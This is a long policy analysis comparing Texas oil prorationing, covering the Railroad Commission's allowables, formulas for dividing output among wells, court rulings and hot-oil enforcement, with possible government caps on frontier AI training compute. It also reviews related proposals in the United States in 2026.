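# Oil prorationing as a model for a government cap on frontier AI training compute

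## What prorationing was and what a cap on training compute would limit

Prorationing was a system of government limits on oil output that Texas and other American oil states adopted around 1930. In Texas, the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas despite its name, set a limit on total production and divided it among the wells. A cap on training compute would be a government limit on the computation ("compute") that companies use to train AI, especially frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. In both cases a regulator sets a limit and has to catch anyone who exceeds it. How much an AI regulator can learn from prorationing depends on what each system measures and why producers would exceed the limit if left alone.

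### Why oil states limited output

Oil moves through porous rock. A working well lowers the pressure around it, so oil flows towards it from all sides, including from under other people's land. According to the law firm Sidley (2020), early Texas courts treated each landowner as the owner of the oil beneath his land and of any oil that drained into it from next door. Under this rule, called the rule of capture, oil belongs to whoever pumps it. An owner who was losing oil to a neighbour had one remedy, which was to drill an "offset" well. A 1930s legal brief in the collection of Lone Dissent concluded that a landowner can prevent the drainage of his land only by draining it himself.

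Under that rule, an owner who leaves oil in the ground to wait for a better price leaves it to his neighbours. The great East Texas field, discovered in October 1930, turned this into a crisis. By June 1931, during the Great Depression, it was producing over 300,000 barrels a day, according to the Texas State Library. *Production Domestic Petroleum Developments in Texas during 1931*, an engineering survey of the time, gives the posted price (the price buyers publicly offered) as 37 cents a barrel on June 3 and 22 cents on July 8, and adds that most of the oil sold for much less. Accounts of the lowest price differ, but the Texas State Library puts it at 6 cents, when a barrel cost about 80 cents to produce.

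The damage was also physical. The commission's chairman, Charles Terrell, complained that operators with a lawsuit pending could "run their wells wide open", take their neighbours' oil and let water into the field. The Texas State Library cites an estimate that the reservoir had already lost a significant part of its natural pressure. That pressure pushes oil towards the wells, so a field that loses it too early produces less oil overall.

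Producers had tried to limit output themselves. According to the Texas State Library, Farish of the Humble oil company worked out a private sharing agreement at the Yates field in West Texas, but it risked being treated as price-fixing under state antitrust law, and two large companies, Gulf and Pure, stayed out. Overproduction continued. Only the state could bind every producer in a field, and in August 1931 the governor sent the National Guard to shut down the East Texas field.

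When the wells reopened in September, the commission's order divided the field's output equally among them. It limited the field to 400,000 barrels a day and each well to 225, regardless of how much the well could produce, according to Resilience's *Tech talk*. Those limits imply 1,778 wells, close to the 1,800 or so that TIME's *East Texas Prorated* counted that month. The 225 barrels were the well's allowable, the amount that a well, field or state may produce in a period. New wells kept coming on, and the allowable fell to 165 barrels by October and to 100 later in the year. Because the allowance was the same for every well, an operator could get another one by drilling another well, which left less for everybody else in the field.

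The law was unsettled on whether prorationing was conservation or price support. In *MacMillan v. Railroad Commission of Texas* (1931), the Western District of Texas found that the threat of overproduction was the compelling reason for the commission's orders and ruled for the challengers. *The Oil Wars* recounts that federal judges later struck down another cut in the East Texas allowable, which left the commission unable to enforce its limits. In 1932 the US Supreme Court upheld Oklahoma's version of prorationing in *Champlin*, largely settling the constitutional question in the regulators' favour.

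Texas law now defines "waste" to include production above "reasonable market demand", which a Texas court interpreted in 1941 as the oil needed for current consumption plus a reasonable amount for storage and working stocks. The law bars the commission from cutting a field's production to fit market demand if the whole field yields less than 10,000 barrels a day. It also came to exempt marginal wells, which have low output, from cuts. Some producers asked the commission to start prorationing again in March 2020, which prompted Sidley to write about it.

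### What compute is and where it goes

The unit of training compute is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one arithmetic operation on a chip. A model is a very large set of numbers that a training program gradually adjusts until the model performs well. Every adjustment takes FLOP, and the total measures the size of the training run. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that an inspector can count and a seller can withhold, and a few companies dominate the steps of making them.

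Developers spend compute on several activities, and a cap has to cover some of them and leave others alone.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns from a vast body of data, much of it text from the internet. Post-training then makes the model useful through further training on selected examples (fine-tuning) or through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that post-training typically needed much less compute than pre-training, though this may not hold for later models. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. One answer takes little compute, but there are so many that inference already used most AI compute when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Experiments are trial runs in which researchers test new algorithms and data.

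These activities are hard to tell apart on the chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts as "capabilities" work experiments, data preparation, training more capable models, and the company's own inference for those purposes, such as running coding agents that help its researchers. It also includes the small share of customer traffic whose transcripts are later used for training. Training compute therefore means all the FLOP counted towards making a model under a stated counting rule, and different rules would give different totals for the same model.

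Large training runs need many chips. In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip commonly used for comparison, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A single H100 would therefore need 10¹¹ seconds, or over three thousand years, to reach that threshold. Ten thousand of them would need about 116 days at full speed, and longer in practice because chips in real use run slower. The chips must also keep exchanging results, so developers usually put them in one large data center with fast links between them. A regulator might therefore be able to find a large run, because it needs thousands of specialized chips in a building that draws a great deal of power.

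### Limiting a run and limiting a period

A cap could limit the size of one training run or the compute that a company or industry uses over a period. A run ceiling limits the training compute of any single model. A research-compute cap limits the share or amount of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable.

Roughly, a run ceiling limits how big models get, while a research-compute cap limits how fast the work goes. Under a run ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, a company could lawfully train ten models of that size in a month and run any number of experiments besides. If there were instead no ceiling but a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP a month on all research, the company could lawfully train one model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by spreading the run over six months and doing no other research.

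Only the research-compute cap resembles an allowable, because both limit a rate. The East Texas allowable of 225 barrels a day did not limit how much a well could produce over its lifetime. A ceiling on the compute used in a single training run would be more like a lifetime limit on each well, which prorationing never imposed.

A run ceiling doesn't limit experiments, which produce algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. A ceiling that holds back capability one year may therefore hold back less the next, and Sastry and colleagues note the concern that compute thresholds would have to change as algorithms and hardware improve. A research-compute cap covers experiments, but someone has to decide which work counts as capabilities research, a term Dean and Larsen concede is hard to define crisply. They would have companies log all their compute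 in GPU-hours (one chip running for an hour), convert different chips into H100-equivalents, and publish how the compute is divided among uses about every two weeks, with an outside auditor checking the figures. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers.

A cap on the share of a company's chips used for training is looser than a cap on the amount of training compute. If a company doubles its stock of chips, a 20% cap allows twice as much training compute as before. The East Texas cap was a total in barrels, so new wells only divided the same total into smaller allowances.

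Unlike a cap, a reporting threshold is a level of training compute above which a developer may still train but has legal duties. The 2023 order set one.

### Counterparts in the two systems

Published comparisons between oil quotas and AI are mostly passing remarks, and they involve OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, rather than Texas. Divergent Compute's *OPEC for Tokens?* (2026) likens the US government's review of new models before release to a production quota, on the ground that both slow the arrival of new supply and support the price of what is already on sale. That comparison concerns finished models and has little to do with training compute. The pairings below are therefore original analysis, not an established view.

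| Part of the oil system | What it did | Nearest counterpart in compute | Where the match is loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field | Held the reservoir that many owners shared | The developers under one common cap | Developers share no pool; one company's run does not drain another's chips |
| Well | Received an allowable | A cluster of chips, owned or rented | A developer can move work between clusters |
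| Barrel | Unit of account | One H100-equivalent for one hour (for a research-compute cap), or FLOP (for a run ceiling) | A chip-hour counts or not according to its purpose |
| Monthly total | Limited output for the period | An industry-wide research-compute cap for a period | No figure like market demand exists to set it by |
| Pipeline receipt | Recorded the oil that a carrier took from a producer | A cloud provider's usage records | Developers that own their chips have no outside carrier |
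| Shipping certificate | Showed that oil was lawful before it travelled | An audited compute statement, required before a model's release | A company can use a model internally and never release it |
| Hot oil | Oil produced or shipped beyond the allowable | Research compute that a company hides, mislabels or moves offshore | Nothing bulky has to reach a buyer |
| Exempt well | Escaped the cuts because its output was low | Small companies and university clusters | Several small clusters might pool their work |

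The row for the field matters most, because the shared reservoir was the reason for prorationing. Texas operators raced because any oil they left in the ground could go to their neighbours. AI companies race too, but for customers and a technical lead, so a cap would need a different justification, most likely the risk that very capable systems pose to people outside the industry. Oil left in the ground this month can still be pumped next month if the neighbours also hold back, but an unused hour of chip time is lost. That is presumably one reason Dean and Larsen want to move compute to customers and safety work rather than switch it off.

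The exemption for small wells is easier to apply to compute. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exempt small-scale computing from any controls, much as Texas exempted its smallest producers, though the recommendation is mainly meant to protect privacy.

### Whether any government has set such a cap

The United States had set neither a run ceiling nor a research-compute cap by the start of December 2026. The evidence here covers only the United States. The closest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the House bill would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that nobody could train or fine-tune such a system until a new federal department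 had its staff and rules in place. That would amount to a run ceiling while the pause lasted. The House and Senate bills are both still in committee.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development in an emergency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That power could stop a producer but would not set a quota. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Export controls restrict which foreign buyers can get advanced chips, but do not limit how much computing anyone may do on them.

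Company leaders' calls in the autumn of 2026 to slow AI development are also still proposals. They include an outline for legislation that Anthropic's chief executive published in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that voters told pollsters AI had influenced their choice, but that it is unclear what the new majority will do about AI. President Trump, who would have to sign any bill, has opposed broad restrictions on AI development.

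## The oil record: how Texas set a monthly total and divided it among wells

Texas capped its oil output month by month for about four decades. After the Second World War, the Railroad Commission estimated how much Texas oil buyers would take, subtracted the output of wells that the law protected from cuts, and allowed every other well the same percentage, called the market-demand factor, of a maximum fixed in advance. Setting this factor took a forecast and a hearing, but disputes over how neighbours in one field should share output were still leading to lawsuits in 1964.

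### How the commission arrived at a total

The first prorationing order covered one field, Hendrick in West Texas, where careless drilling had flooded more than half the wells within a year of discovery. According to the Texas State Library, the commission limited Hendrick to 150,000 barrels a day, a fifth of its maximum. In 1930 it limited the whole state to 750,000 barrels a day, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2020). By 1941 the commission was issuing statewide orders every few weeks. Blair (1942), a Texas appeals judge, lists four between March 5 and May 26 of that year. They held the state's total to market demand, divided it among the fields and required wells to shut down on certain days.

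The law firm Jackson Walker (2020) explains that Texas law allows the commission to cut production to match demand only after it has held a formal hearing, found that excess production exists or is imminent, and estimated reasonable market demand. The statute, as quoted by the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (1941), also counted output beyond "transportation or market facilities" as waste, so a shortage of pipelines could justify a cut.

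Accounts of the oil system usually name two inputs to the demand figure. Refiners and other buyers filed "nominations" stating how much crude they meant to take in the coming month, and the federal Bureau of Mines forecast demand for each state's oil. Nominations are easier to follow in natural gas, which the commission prorated under a separate law requiring a demand figure for each reservoir by the 20th of the month before. Hughes (1961), in *Railroad Commission v. Rudman*, a Texas appeals opinion, called gas buyers' nominations the best forecast available, since the commission could hardly know more about the need for gas than the buyers did. Hughes added that the nominations were often wrong, partly because of the weather.

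In the two gas fields at issue, the commission had tried to avoid forecasting errors by giving each well a percentage of whatever the field produced and correcting any excess in later months. In August 1959 one group of owners took about half of one field's gas when its share was about 5%. Hughes upheld the method, but the Texas Supreme Court reversed the decision in July 1961 because the gas law required the commission to fix allowables in advance, according to the commission's chronology, *History of the Railroad Commission 1960-1979*.

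After the commission set a state total, it had to divide that total among fields. A Texas appeals court held in December 1941 that all fields had to share any cut fairly. In 1944 the Texas Supreme Court added that each field was due a fair share of the state's demand, but that the commission did not have to calculate demand separately for each field. The Railroad Commission of Texas lists both rulings in the earlier volume of its chronology, *History of the Railroad Commission 1940-1959*.

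### The schedule of maximums and the factor

The commission applied the cut to a daily maximum for each well, which it took from a schedule called the yardstick. The maximum depended on the well's depth and the acreage assigned to it. *The Combined Effects of Prorationing, the Depletion Allowance and Import Quotas* (Kahn, 1970) gives figures from the 1965 version for wells with 40 acres each: 74 barrels a day for a well less than 2,000 feet deep, 157 at 9,000 to 9,500 feet, and 400 at 14,000 to 14,500 feet. Deeper wells got more because they cost more to drill and run. The 1965 yardstick applied to fields discovered from that year on, and older fields kept the one from 1947. The yardstick maximum could be far below what a well could physically produce.

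The commission often announced the factor as a number of producing days. If it allowed nine days in a 31-day month, a well could produce its daily maximum on only those days, or 29% of a full month's schedule. Time describes a cut, probably in 1958, from an eleven-day rate to nine days for March, which lowered the flow from the state's 182,000 wells by 513,814 barrels a day.

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose buyers want 1,000,000 barrels a day and exempt wells produce 400,000 of them. The remaining wells have yardstick maximums that add up to 2,000,000. Then

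factor = (demand − exempt output) ÷ sum of the other wells' maximums = (1,000,000 − 400,000) ÷ 2,000,000 = 30%.

A well with a maximum of 157 barrels may produce about 47 a day. If demand falls by 10%, to 900,000 barrels, the exempt wells still produce 400,000, so the rest share 500,000 and the factor falls to 25%. The 157-barrel well may then produce about 39. Because the non-exempt wells absorb the whole cut, their output falls by a sixth.

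New wells also lower the factor. If demand stays at 1,000,000 but operators drill enough ordinary wells to raise the sum of the maximums to 2,400,000, the factor falls to 25% and the existing wells again lose a sixth of their allowed output. An extra 100,000 barrels a day from exempt wells would by itself have the same effect.

### Dividing a field's total among its wells

Some fields had their own formulas for sharing their total. The formula determined whether an owner could get more oil by drilling another well. In a second invented example, two neighbours, Adams and Brown, each own 40 acres over the same reservoir and may together produce 500 barrels a day. Adams has one well that could produce 600 barrels a day. Brown has four wells that could produce 100 each, and then drills a fifth with the same capacity.

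| Basis of division | Adams, before | Brown, before | Adams, after the fifth well | Brown, after the fifth well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal share per well | 100 | 400 | 83 | 417 |
| Acreage | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Potential (what the wells could produce) | 300 | 200 | 273 | 227 |
| Half per well, half by acreage | 175 | 325 | 167 | 333 |

Brown's fifth well doesn't raise the total. Under equal shares, it moves 17 barrels a day from Adams to Brown, and Adams's best response is to drill a second well, which would raise Adams's share from 83 barrels to 143. Division by potential also rewards Brown for the new well, and in this case by more. Only division by acreage gives Brown no reason to drill it, because drilling doesn't add acres.

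East Texas roughly followed the pattern in the first row. The field's first order, in April 1931, allowed each well more than 1,000 barrels a day, according to UTCLE, the University of Texas's legal education programme. The allowance per well then fell by about nine-tenths, from 225 barrels a day in September 1931 to about 20 by 1938, although the field's total rose by nearly a third over the same period, to 522,000 barrels a day.

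The commission had a rule on the distance between wells, but it often granted exceptions, especially to owners of small or oddly shaped tracts. Operators also argued that more wells meant more oil from the whole field. The Texas Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1942 and allowed exceptions to prevent waste only where the area to be drilled had unusual conditions.

### Why the courts deferred to the regulator

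Rowan & Nichols, an oil company with wells in the "Fairway", a deep and rich part of the East Texas field, challenged the field's formula in federal court. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Rowan & Nichols Oil Co* (1940) describes the formula, set by an order from the autumn of 1938. Each well could produce 2.32% of its "hourly potential", the amount it could produce in an hour with the flow unrestricted. Marginal wells could produce up to 20 barrels a day regardless of this limit. They produced about 385,000 of the field's 522,000 barrels a day, which at 20 barrels each implies at least 19,000 such wells.

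That left about 22 barrels a day for each of the company's wells. The order nominally divided the oil by each well's potential, but a rich well got only about two barrels more than a poor one. The company argued that this was a flat allowance per well and that neighbours with many wells on small tracts were draining its oil. It said the only fair basis was the volume of oil-bearing sand under each lease. Two lower courts agreed and blocked the order.

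The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts on June 3, 1940. Justice Frankfurter, writing for the majority, held that the choice of formula belonged to the commission. He made no finding that the formula was fair, and allowed that the lower courts' judgment might have been wiser than the commission's. Experts on both sides had contradicted each other with equal confidence about geology and drainage, and he thought it presumptuous for judges to settle such questions. The commission's witnesses had testified that estimating the oil under any one tract was still largely guesswork, and that a well's potential reflected the relevant factors at least in part. They also said oil was slowly moving east through the field, so the formula the company preferred would give it more than its share.

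Frankfurter also defended the exceptions for small tracts. He reasoned that an owner without a well would lose his oil to the neighbours, and that the commission could consider what closing thousands of small wells would do to the state's economy. If drainage became serious, the commission could later change the order, which he described as one item in "a continuous series of adjustments".

Three justices dissented. Justice Roberts wrote that the company had accused the state of confiscating its property, a more serious charge than unfairness, and that courts had a duty to test it. The trial judge had made detailed findings and noted that the commission's own engineers admitted the scheme allocated oil per well. The dispute was over whether dividing a limited total is a technical judgement, which a court can leave to a specialist agency, or a transfer of property from one owner to another.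 In East Texas it was both, and the majority's answer had the practical advantage of letting the field keep operating under some formula while the experts continued to disagree.

The Court upheld the commission again in a second *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Rowan & Nichols Oil Co.* (1941). In 1943 it told federal courts to leave such disputes to the state courts.

Those courts deferred to the commission at first. In 1944 the commission ordered a formula for the Hawkins field that divided half of the total equally among the wells and half by surface acreage. The formula did not apply to marginal wells (McClendon 1946, *Railroad Commission v. Humble Oil & Refining Co*). The appeals court upheld the formula, although it let small tracts drain oil from their neighbours, and remarked that the commission could not cut a small tract's allowable so far that its owner could no longer drill and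 run a well at a reasonable profit.

In 1961 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a similar formula for the Normanna gas field, which divided one-third of the total equally among wells and two-thirds by acreage. According to the Railroad Commission of Texas, the formula let a 0.3-acre tract produce over 200 times as much gas as an adjoining 230-acre tract. That figure must be per acre, because the formula gave the larger tract more in total. But in 1964 the court upheld a one-third, two-thirds formula for the Appling field, because operators had spent large sums relying on it for four years without objection.

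After the Normanna decision, the commission divided that field's gas entirely by acreage, with special allowables for small tracts that had no reasonable chance to join with their neighbours. In 1965, after more than thirty years of prorationing, the legislature gave the commission power to pool separate interests around a single well, so that a small owner could share in the output without drilling his own.

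### Marginal wells and who bore the cuts

The marginal-well exemption was justified as a conservation measure. A very low-output well barely covers its running costs, so a cut may lead the owner to abandon it, and the oil still in the ground may then be lost for good. In 1941 the legislature redefined marginal wells and barred the commission from cutting their output below limits set by statute. The commission could still limit the water that a marginal well brought up, as a Texas court confirmed in 1943, because that rule served conservation rather than market demand.

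Kahn, an economist who testified before a US Senate subcommittee in 1969, doubted that low-output wells would close. He cited an example from Paul Homan, who had traced the history of state production controls with Wallace Lovejoy in *Economic Aspects of Oil Conservation Regulation* (1967). Some 20,000 wells in Pennsylvania averaged less than half a barrel a day and kept operating. Kahn also objected that saving oil has a cost, like any other investment. He argued that if a price of $3 a barrel is justified because it keeps some poor wells open, $10 would be better still, and society has to stop somewhere.

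The cuts fell mostly on the wells that could produce oil most cheaply. Kahn thought that young, free-flowing wells could have supplied most of the country's needs at perhaps $2 a barrel or less, while many others would have shut down if the price had gone much below $3. The yardstick also gave deeper wells larger quotas because they cost more. Kahn attributed this to politics, saying that in a democracy a government that runs a cartel has to keep nearly everyone in business. *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization* (2001) likewise concludes that political factors shaped Texas quotas in favour of high-cost producers and reduced the total profit of the oil-producing states' cartel.

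Texas wells averaged about 15 barrels a day during the 1960s, though many could have produced hundreds or even thousands, according to the Texas Observer (1982). The magazine was reviewing the work of a writer named Prindle, who defended the commission by arguing that every barrel of reserves is worth whatever it costs to keep it available. That case was easier to make after the oil shortages of the 1970s than in 1962.

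The exemption also gave owners a reason to have their wells classed as weak. In *Railroad Commission v. Sample*, new operators filed test reports for nine wells on a lease, and the commission moved the wells from its ordinary class to a marginal one. Their combined allowable rose from about 49 barrels a day to about 150. The commission ran its own tests in October 1962 and returned the wells to the ordinary class. Under cuts as deep as those of 1962, a test showing that a well was weaker could triple the amount its owner was allowed to produce.

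### From 97 days to 100%

The commission's cuts deepened for most of the 1950s. According to Kahn, wells under control were allowed to produce on 366 days in 1948 (a leap year), 278 in 1949, 261 in 1952 during the Korean War, 194 in 1954, 122 in 1958 and a low of 97 in 1962. The 1962 figure is equivalent to a factor of about 27% for the year.

Kahn blamed part of this decline on the system itself. Because the state cut output whenever demand weakened, the price did not fall, and investors kept drilling. The number of exploratory wells drilled per year rose from 5,600 in 1945 to 16,200 in 1956. Each new well that came under control took a share of the same demand, so the allowed producing days fell further and the cost per barrel rose until it had used up the profit that had drawn investors in. Kahn also put much of the blame on tax breaks for drilling, so the figures don't isolate the effect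 of prorationing. His explanation is consistent with how the factor was calculated, since extra capacity lowers everyone's percentage.

Demand eventually caught up with Texas's capacity. During the Middle East crisis of July 1967, the commission raised the state's allowable to a record 3,166,000 barrels a day. On March 16, 1972, it set the factor at 100% for the following month. Two weeks later it held the East Texas field back from the increase while it considered what to do there. According to UTCLE, demand had run far beyond what Texas could produce. The Texas Observer (2008) dates the end of American dominance of the world oil business to the March 16 meeting, because Texas no longer had spare output to release. *Railroad Commission of Texas to Consider Market-Demand Prorationing of Oil Production* (Hays, Baird and Howell, 2020) gives 1973 as the last year of prorationing, but the commission's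 own order is from 1972.

The factor stayed at 100% until November 1976, when the commission cut it to 99%. The cut removed only 7,500 barrels a day, and the chairman presented it as a message to the federal government about energy conservation and domestic drilling. The law and the schedule both remained. According to Sidley, the yardstick still sets maximums for Texas wells. A factor of 100% therefore removes the cut for market demand but leaves each well's own limit in place.

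### The petition of 2020

The power to prorate came up again when the pandemic cut demand for oil. On March 30, 2020, two producers, Pioneer Natural Resources and Parsley Energy, filed a motion asking the commission to determine reasonable market demand, decide whether waste was occurring or imminent, and, if appropriate, order prorationing (The Texas Lawbook, *Impressions from the TRRC's Historic Decision Against Prorationing*, 2020). Reed Smith reports that producers were already shutting wells, but the two companies argued that piecemeal shutdowns would cause more waste and that only a statewide order could make the process fair and orderly. They expected storage to fill up and prices to stay below $10 a barrel for a long time.

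The hearing on April 14 lasted ten hours and had more than 50 speakers. Supporters argued that prorationing would give smaller independent producers a chance to supply part of the reduced demand, according to the law firm King & Spalding (2020). Opponents included the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association. Green (2020) wrote for the institute in *The Perils of a Proposal to Prorate Texas Production* that an order would help some operators and hurt others, and that other states and countries would probably produce more if Texas produced less. He also pointed to the Canadian province of Alberta, which ordered cuts in December 2018. The price of its crude improved for a while, but a little over a year later it was lower relative to other crude oils than before the cuts.

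One of the three commissioners, Ryan Sitton, then released a draft order that would have cut Texas output by 20%, or about a million barrels a day, until world demand passed 85 million barrels a day. The cut would have applied only if other states and countries together removed 4 million barrels a day, and it would have exempted operators producing less than 1,000 barrels a day. On April 20 the benchmark American crude price fell below zero for the first time, to minus $37.63 a barrel, according to Argus Media's *Texas oil proration is dead, regulator says*. The commission met the next day and postponed a vote to study the legal risks.

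On May 5 the chairman, Wayne Christian, and Commissioner Christi Craddick dismissed the motion. Christian said that other states and countries were unwilling to cut, that operators should act in their own interests in a free market, and that having a remedy was no reason to use it. He blamed the slump mostly on lost demand, which a cut in Texas would not bring back. PB Oil and Gas Magazine quotes him as saying, "This problem is 90 percent demand". Weeks earlier, in remarks that Green quotes, Christian had also objected that the commission had not prorated oil in over forty years, had no staff with experience of it, and had at best limited computer systems for it.

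Sitton complained that the commission had never properly determined whether waste was occurring. Christian replied that the hearings had given the commissioners ample opportunity to do so. The law requires the commission to act if it finds waste, so by dismissing the motion it avoided a finding that would have forced it to act. In the decades of prorationing, other oil states had limited their output alongside Texas. In 2020 Christian said there were no such willing partners, and he disliked the idea in any case.

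### What a compute regulator would need

A regulator that capped research compute would first need a stated standard for the total. The Texas statute used "reasonable market demand", and the state had a procedure for converting that into a number of barrels. Demand can't be the standard for compute, because the point of a cap would be to hold companies below what they want to use. The statute would have to name something else, such as the amount of research that outside safety testers can keep up with, and say who estimates it and on what evidence. That would be much harder to measure than oil sales. In *Rowan & Nichols*, the court deferred to an agency that was carrying out a statute by established procedure, and a compute agency with a vague mandate could not count on the same deference.

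A compute cap would also need a schedule of maximums, so that changing one percentage each period would change every company's limit. Companies will try to get more of whatever the schedule counts. If each cluster of chips has its own maximum, they will split their clusters, much as Texas operators drilled extra wells. If the maximum depends on the number of chips installed, they will buy more chips. In Texas, acreage held up best as a basis for maximums because drilling could not create more of it. The nearest equivalent in compute may be a company's chip count on some past date, which nobody can inflate afterwards, though it would penalise newcomers. Proposals from 2026 directly address the policy choice of how to divide a limit among AI companies.

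A cap that exempted small users would need to limit their combined compute. In East Texas the exempt wells took nearly three-quarters of the field's total, so a 10% cut to the field would have reduced the remaining wells' output by about 38%. If small clusters came to do most AI research, the cap would severely restrict a few large laboratories but leave most of the research exempt.

Finally, the regulator would have to revise the figures regularly, partly to keep up with algorithmic progress. Monthly orders let Texas correct a bad forecast within weeks, and they gave the courts a reason to tolerate a formula that might be wrong. A regulator should probably keep collecting usage figures and recalculating the factor even when the cap isn't binding. Texas set its factor at 100% in 1972, and by 2020 nobody on the commission's staff had ever prorated oil.

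## The oil record: how output was metered and evasion curbed

An allowable only limits output if the regulator knows how much each operator produces. Texas had thousands of wells and few inspectors, so the Railroad Commission came to depend on records of the oil after it left the well. Producers, carriers and refiners each reported the same barrels, and from 1935 oil leaving East Texas for another state needed a federal certificate. Regulators could use these records to detect that an operator had shipped too much oil, but not to determine whose land the oil came from, and some East Texas operators exploited that gap for years.

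### From the well to the refinery

Oil came up mixed with gas and water. The operator separated these out and ran the oil into a steel tank on the lease, the tract he had the right to drill. A worker lowered a measuring tape into the tank, and a table converted the depth into barrels. Wells on the same lease often shared a tank, so it measured only their combined output. The operator estimated each well's share from occasional tests of that well alone.

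The second measurement came when a buyer took the oil. A pipeline company's gauger measured the tank before and after emptying it and wrote a receipt, called a run ticket, that determined what the buyer owed. The seller wanted a high figure and the buyer a low one, so each had a reason to check the other.

Federal rules of July 1933 required every producer to report these figures in a monthly statement under oath, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Panama Refining Co v. Ryan*. Another rule covered refiners, some of whom challenged it in court (Sibley, 1934, *Ryan v. Panama Refining Co*). Texas already required the same reports from producers, and by the end of 1934 it required similar ones from refiners. The government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that the reports took little time, because operators needed the same figures to run their businesses and pay their taxes.

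Suppose a well has an allowable of 225 barrels a day, or 6,750 in a 30-day month. It produces 9,000, but its owner reports 6,750. If the pipeline company reports taking 9,000 barrels from that lease, the commission can see the 2,250-barrel gap without visiting the well. To hide it, the owner has to persuade the pipeline company to lie too, and the company then has to account for the extra 2,250 barrels when it delivers to a refinery. The government's lawyers similarly argued in 1934 that reports from people who obeyed the law helped expose those who did not.

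Buyers and sellers check each other less reliably under a quota. They disagree about the price of a barrel, but both can gain from hiding one that exceeds the allowable, especially if the seller offers it at a discount. *Bribery Charged In Oil Scandals* (The Texas Observer, 1962) reports that the president of a Dallas oil company told state legislators that year that lease operators and pipeline gaugers were still working together to produce oil illegally.

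The commission had authority over oil pipelines before prorationing began. A 1917 Texas law made them common carriers, like railways, and put the commission in charge of keeping them open to everyone's oil, according to the Texas State Library.

### Carrying a surplus or shortfall into later months

A well rarely produces exactly its allowable, so the commission kept a running balance for each one. Its natural gas rules document this practice best. In 1956 it gave each well in the Puckett-Ellenberger gas field a fixed percentage of the field's output, the method later at issue in the *Rudman* case. The percentage depended on the volume of gas-bearing rock and the pressure in the reservoir. If the field produced 1,000 units in a month, a well with a 10% share was due 100. A well that had produced 130 had to produce 30 less than its share over the following months, and a well that had fallen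 short could catch up. According to the Railroad Commission of Texas, an appeals court upheld this order in 1957.

After the Texas Supreme Court's 1961 ruling in *Rudman*, the commission had to fix gas allowables in advance. Rules from 1992 based them mainly on forecasts and kept the running balance of each well's output against its allowable. Oil & Gas Journal's *TRC Plans to Fine Tune Gas Prorationing Rules* (1993) explains that a well had up to a year to make up its "underage", the amount by which it had fallen short of its allowable. The commission could also cancel excess underage twice a year. Producers could therefore hold gas off the market for a while without losing it to a neighbour in the same field.

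Wells too weak to produce their full allowables could reduce the allowables of stronger wells. A hypothetical field has a forecast demand of 1,000 units a month and two wells, each with an allowable of 500. One well can produce only 200, so the field produces 700 and the weak well gains 300 units of underage each month that it can never use. The commission compared forecasts with production three months later and corrected the current forecast for the difference. It would cut this field's forecast from 1,000 to 700 and give each well 350. The strong well would lose 150 units a month because the other could not produce its allowable.

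To fix this, the commission created a special class for about 7,000 gas wells that had produced 70% or less of their allowables for twelve months in a row. It based their new limits on their most recent month's production, and officials expected the changes to eliminate about 60% of all accumulated underage, according to the Oil & Gas Journal.

A cap on research compute would need similar accounts, but they would work less well. A company that exceeded its limit in January would keep the model it trained, even if its February limit were cut to compensate. Saved allowances would also be riskier for compute than for oil. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP a month, a company with about 46,000 H100s running at full speed could save eleven months' allowance and use it with the twelfth to train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one month. Without saving, the same run would take a year. A regulator that wants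 to slow development would have good reason to make unused allowances expire within a month or two.

### Policing East Texas well by well

The commission first tried to enforce its limits at the wells. In early 1931 it employed one engineer and no geologists, and its field inspectors were poorly paid. Some took bribes, according to *The Oil Wars*. The commission's first order for East Texas limited output to 90,000 barrels a day. A former governor and a newspaper editor quickly got a court to block the order, and many operators ignored the commission.

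Estimates of the excess are rough. *The Oil Wars* puts the field's output at about 600,000 barrels a day by the summer of 1931 and over a million in August, but also describes August's output as twice the commission's limit. The commission's July order resembled Governor Sterling's plan to hold the field to 200,000 barrels a day. These figures put the excess between 200,000 and 800,000 barrels a day. Not all of it was clearly illegal, since a federal court had ruled that summer that the commission could limit output only to prevent physical waste.

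On August 17 Sterling declared a state of insurrection in four counties and sent 1,100 soldiers, who had shut every well in the field by noon the next day. The shutdown was easy to enforce because soldiers could see whether a well was running. When the wells reopened in September, the troops had the harder job of holding each one to 225 barrels a day. Operators kept exceeding the limit and smuggling the excess, called "hot oil," across state lines. Many of the commission's investigators took bribes to ignore violations. Sterling gave military courts the power to try violators, but the evasion continued.

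In February 1932 a federal judge ruled that Sterling had no right to impose martial law, and operators returned to full production. The troops could keep the peace but no longer enforce the limits. By then the state had replaced the original guardsmen with inexperienced men, many of them recently unemployed. Operators with shotguns met the commission's inspectors, and during 1932 the courts suspended all 19 of its prorationing orders, according to *The Oil Wars*.

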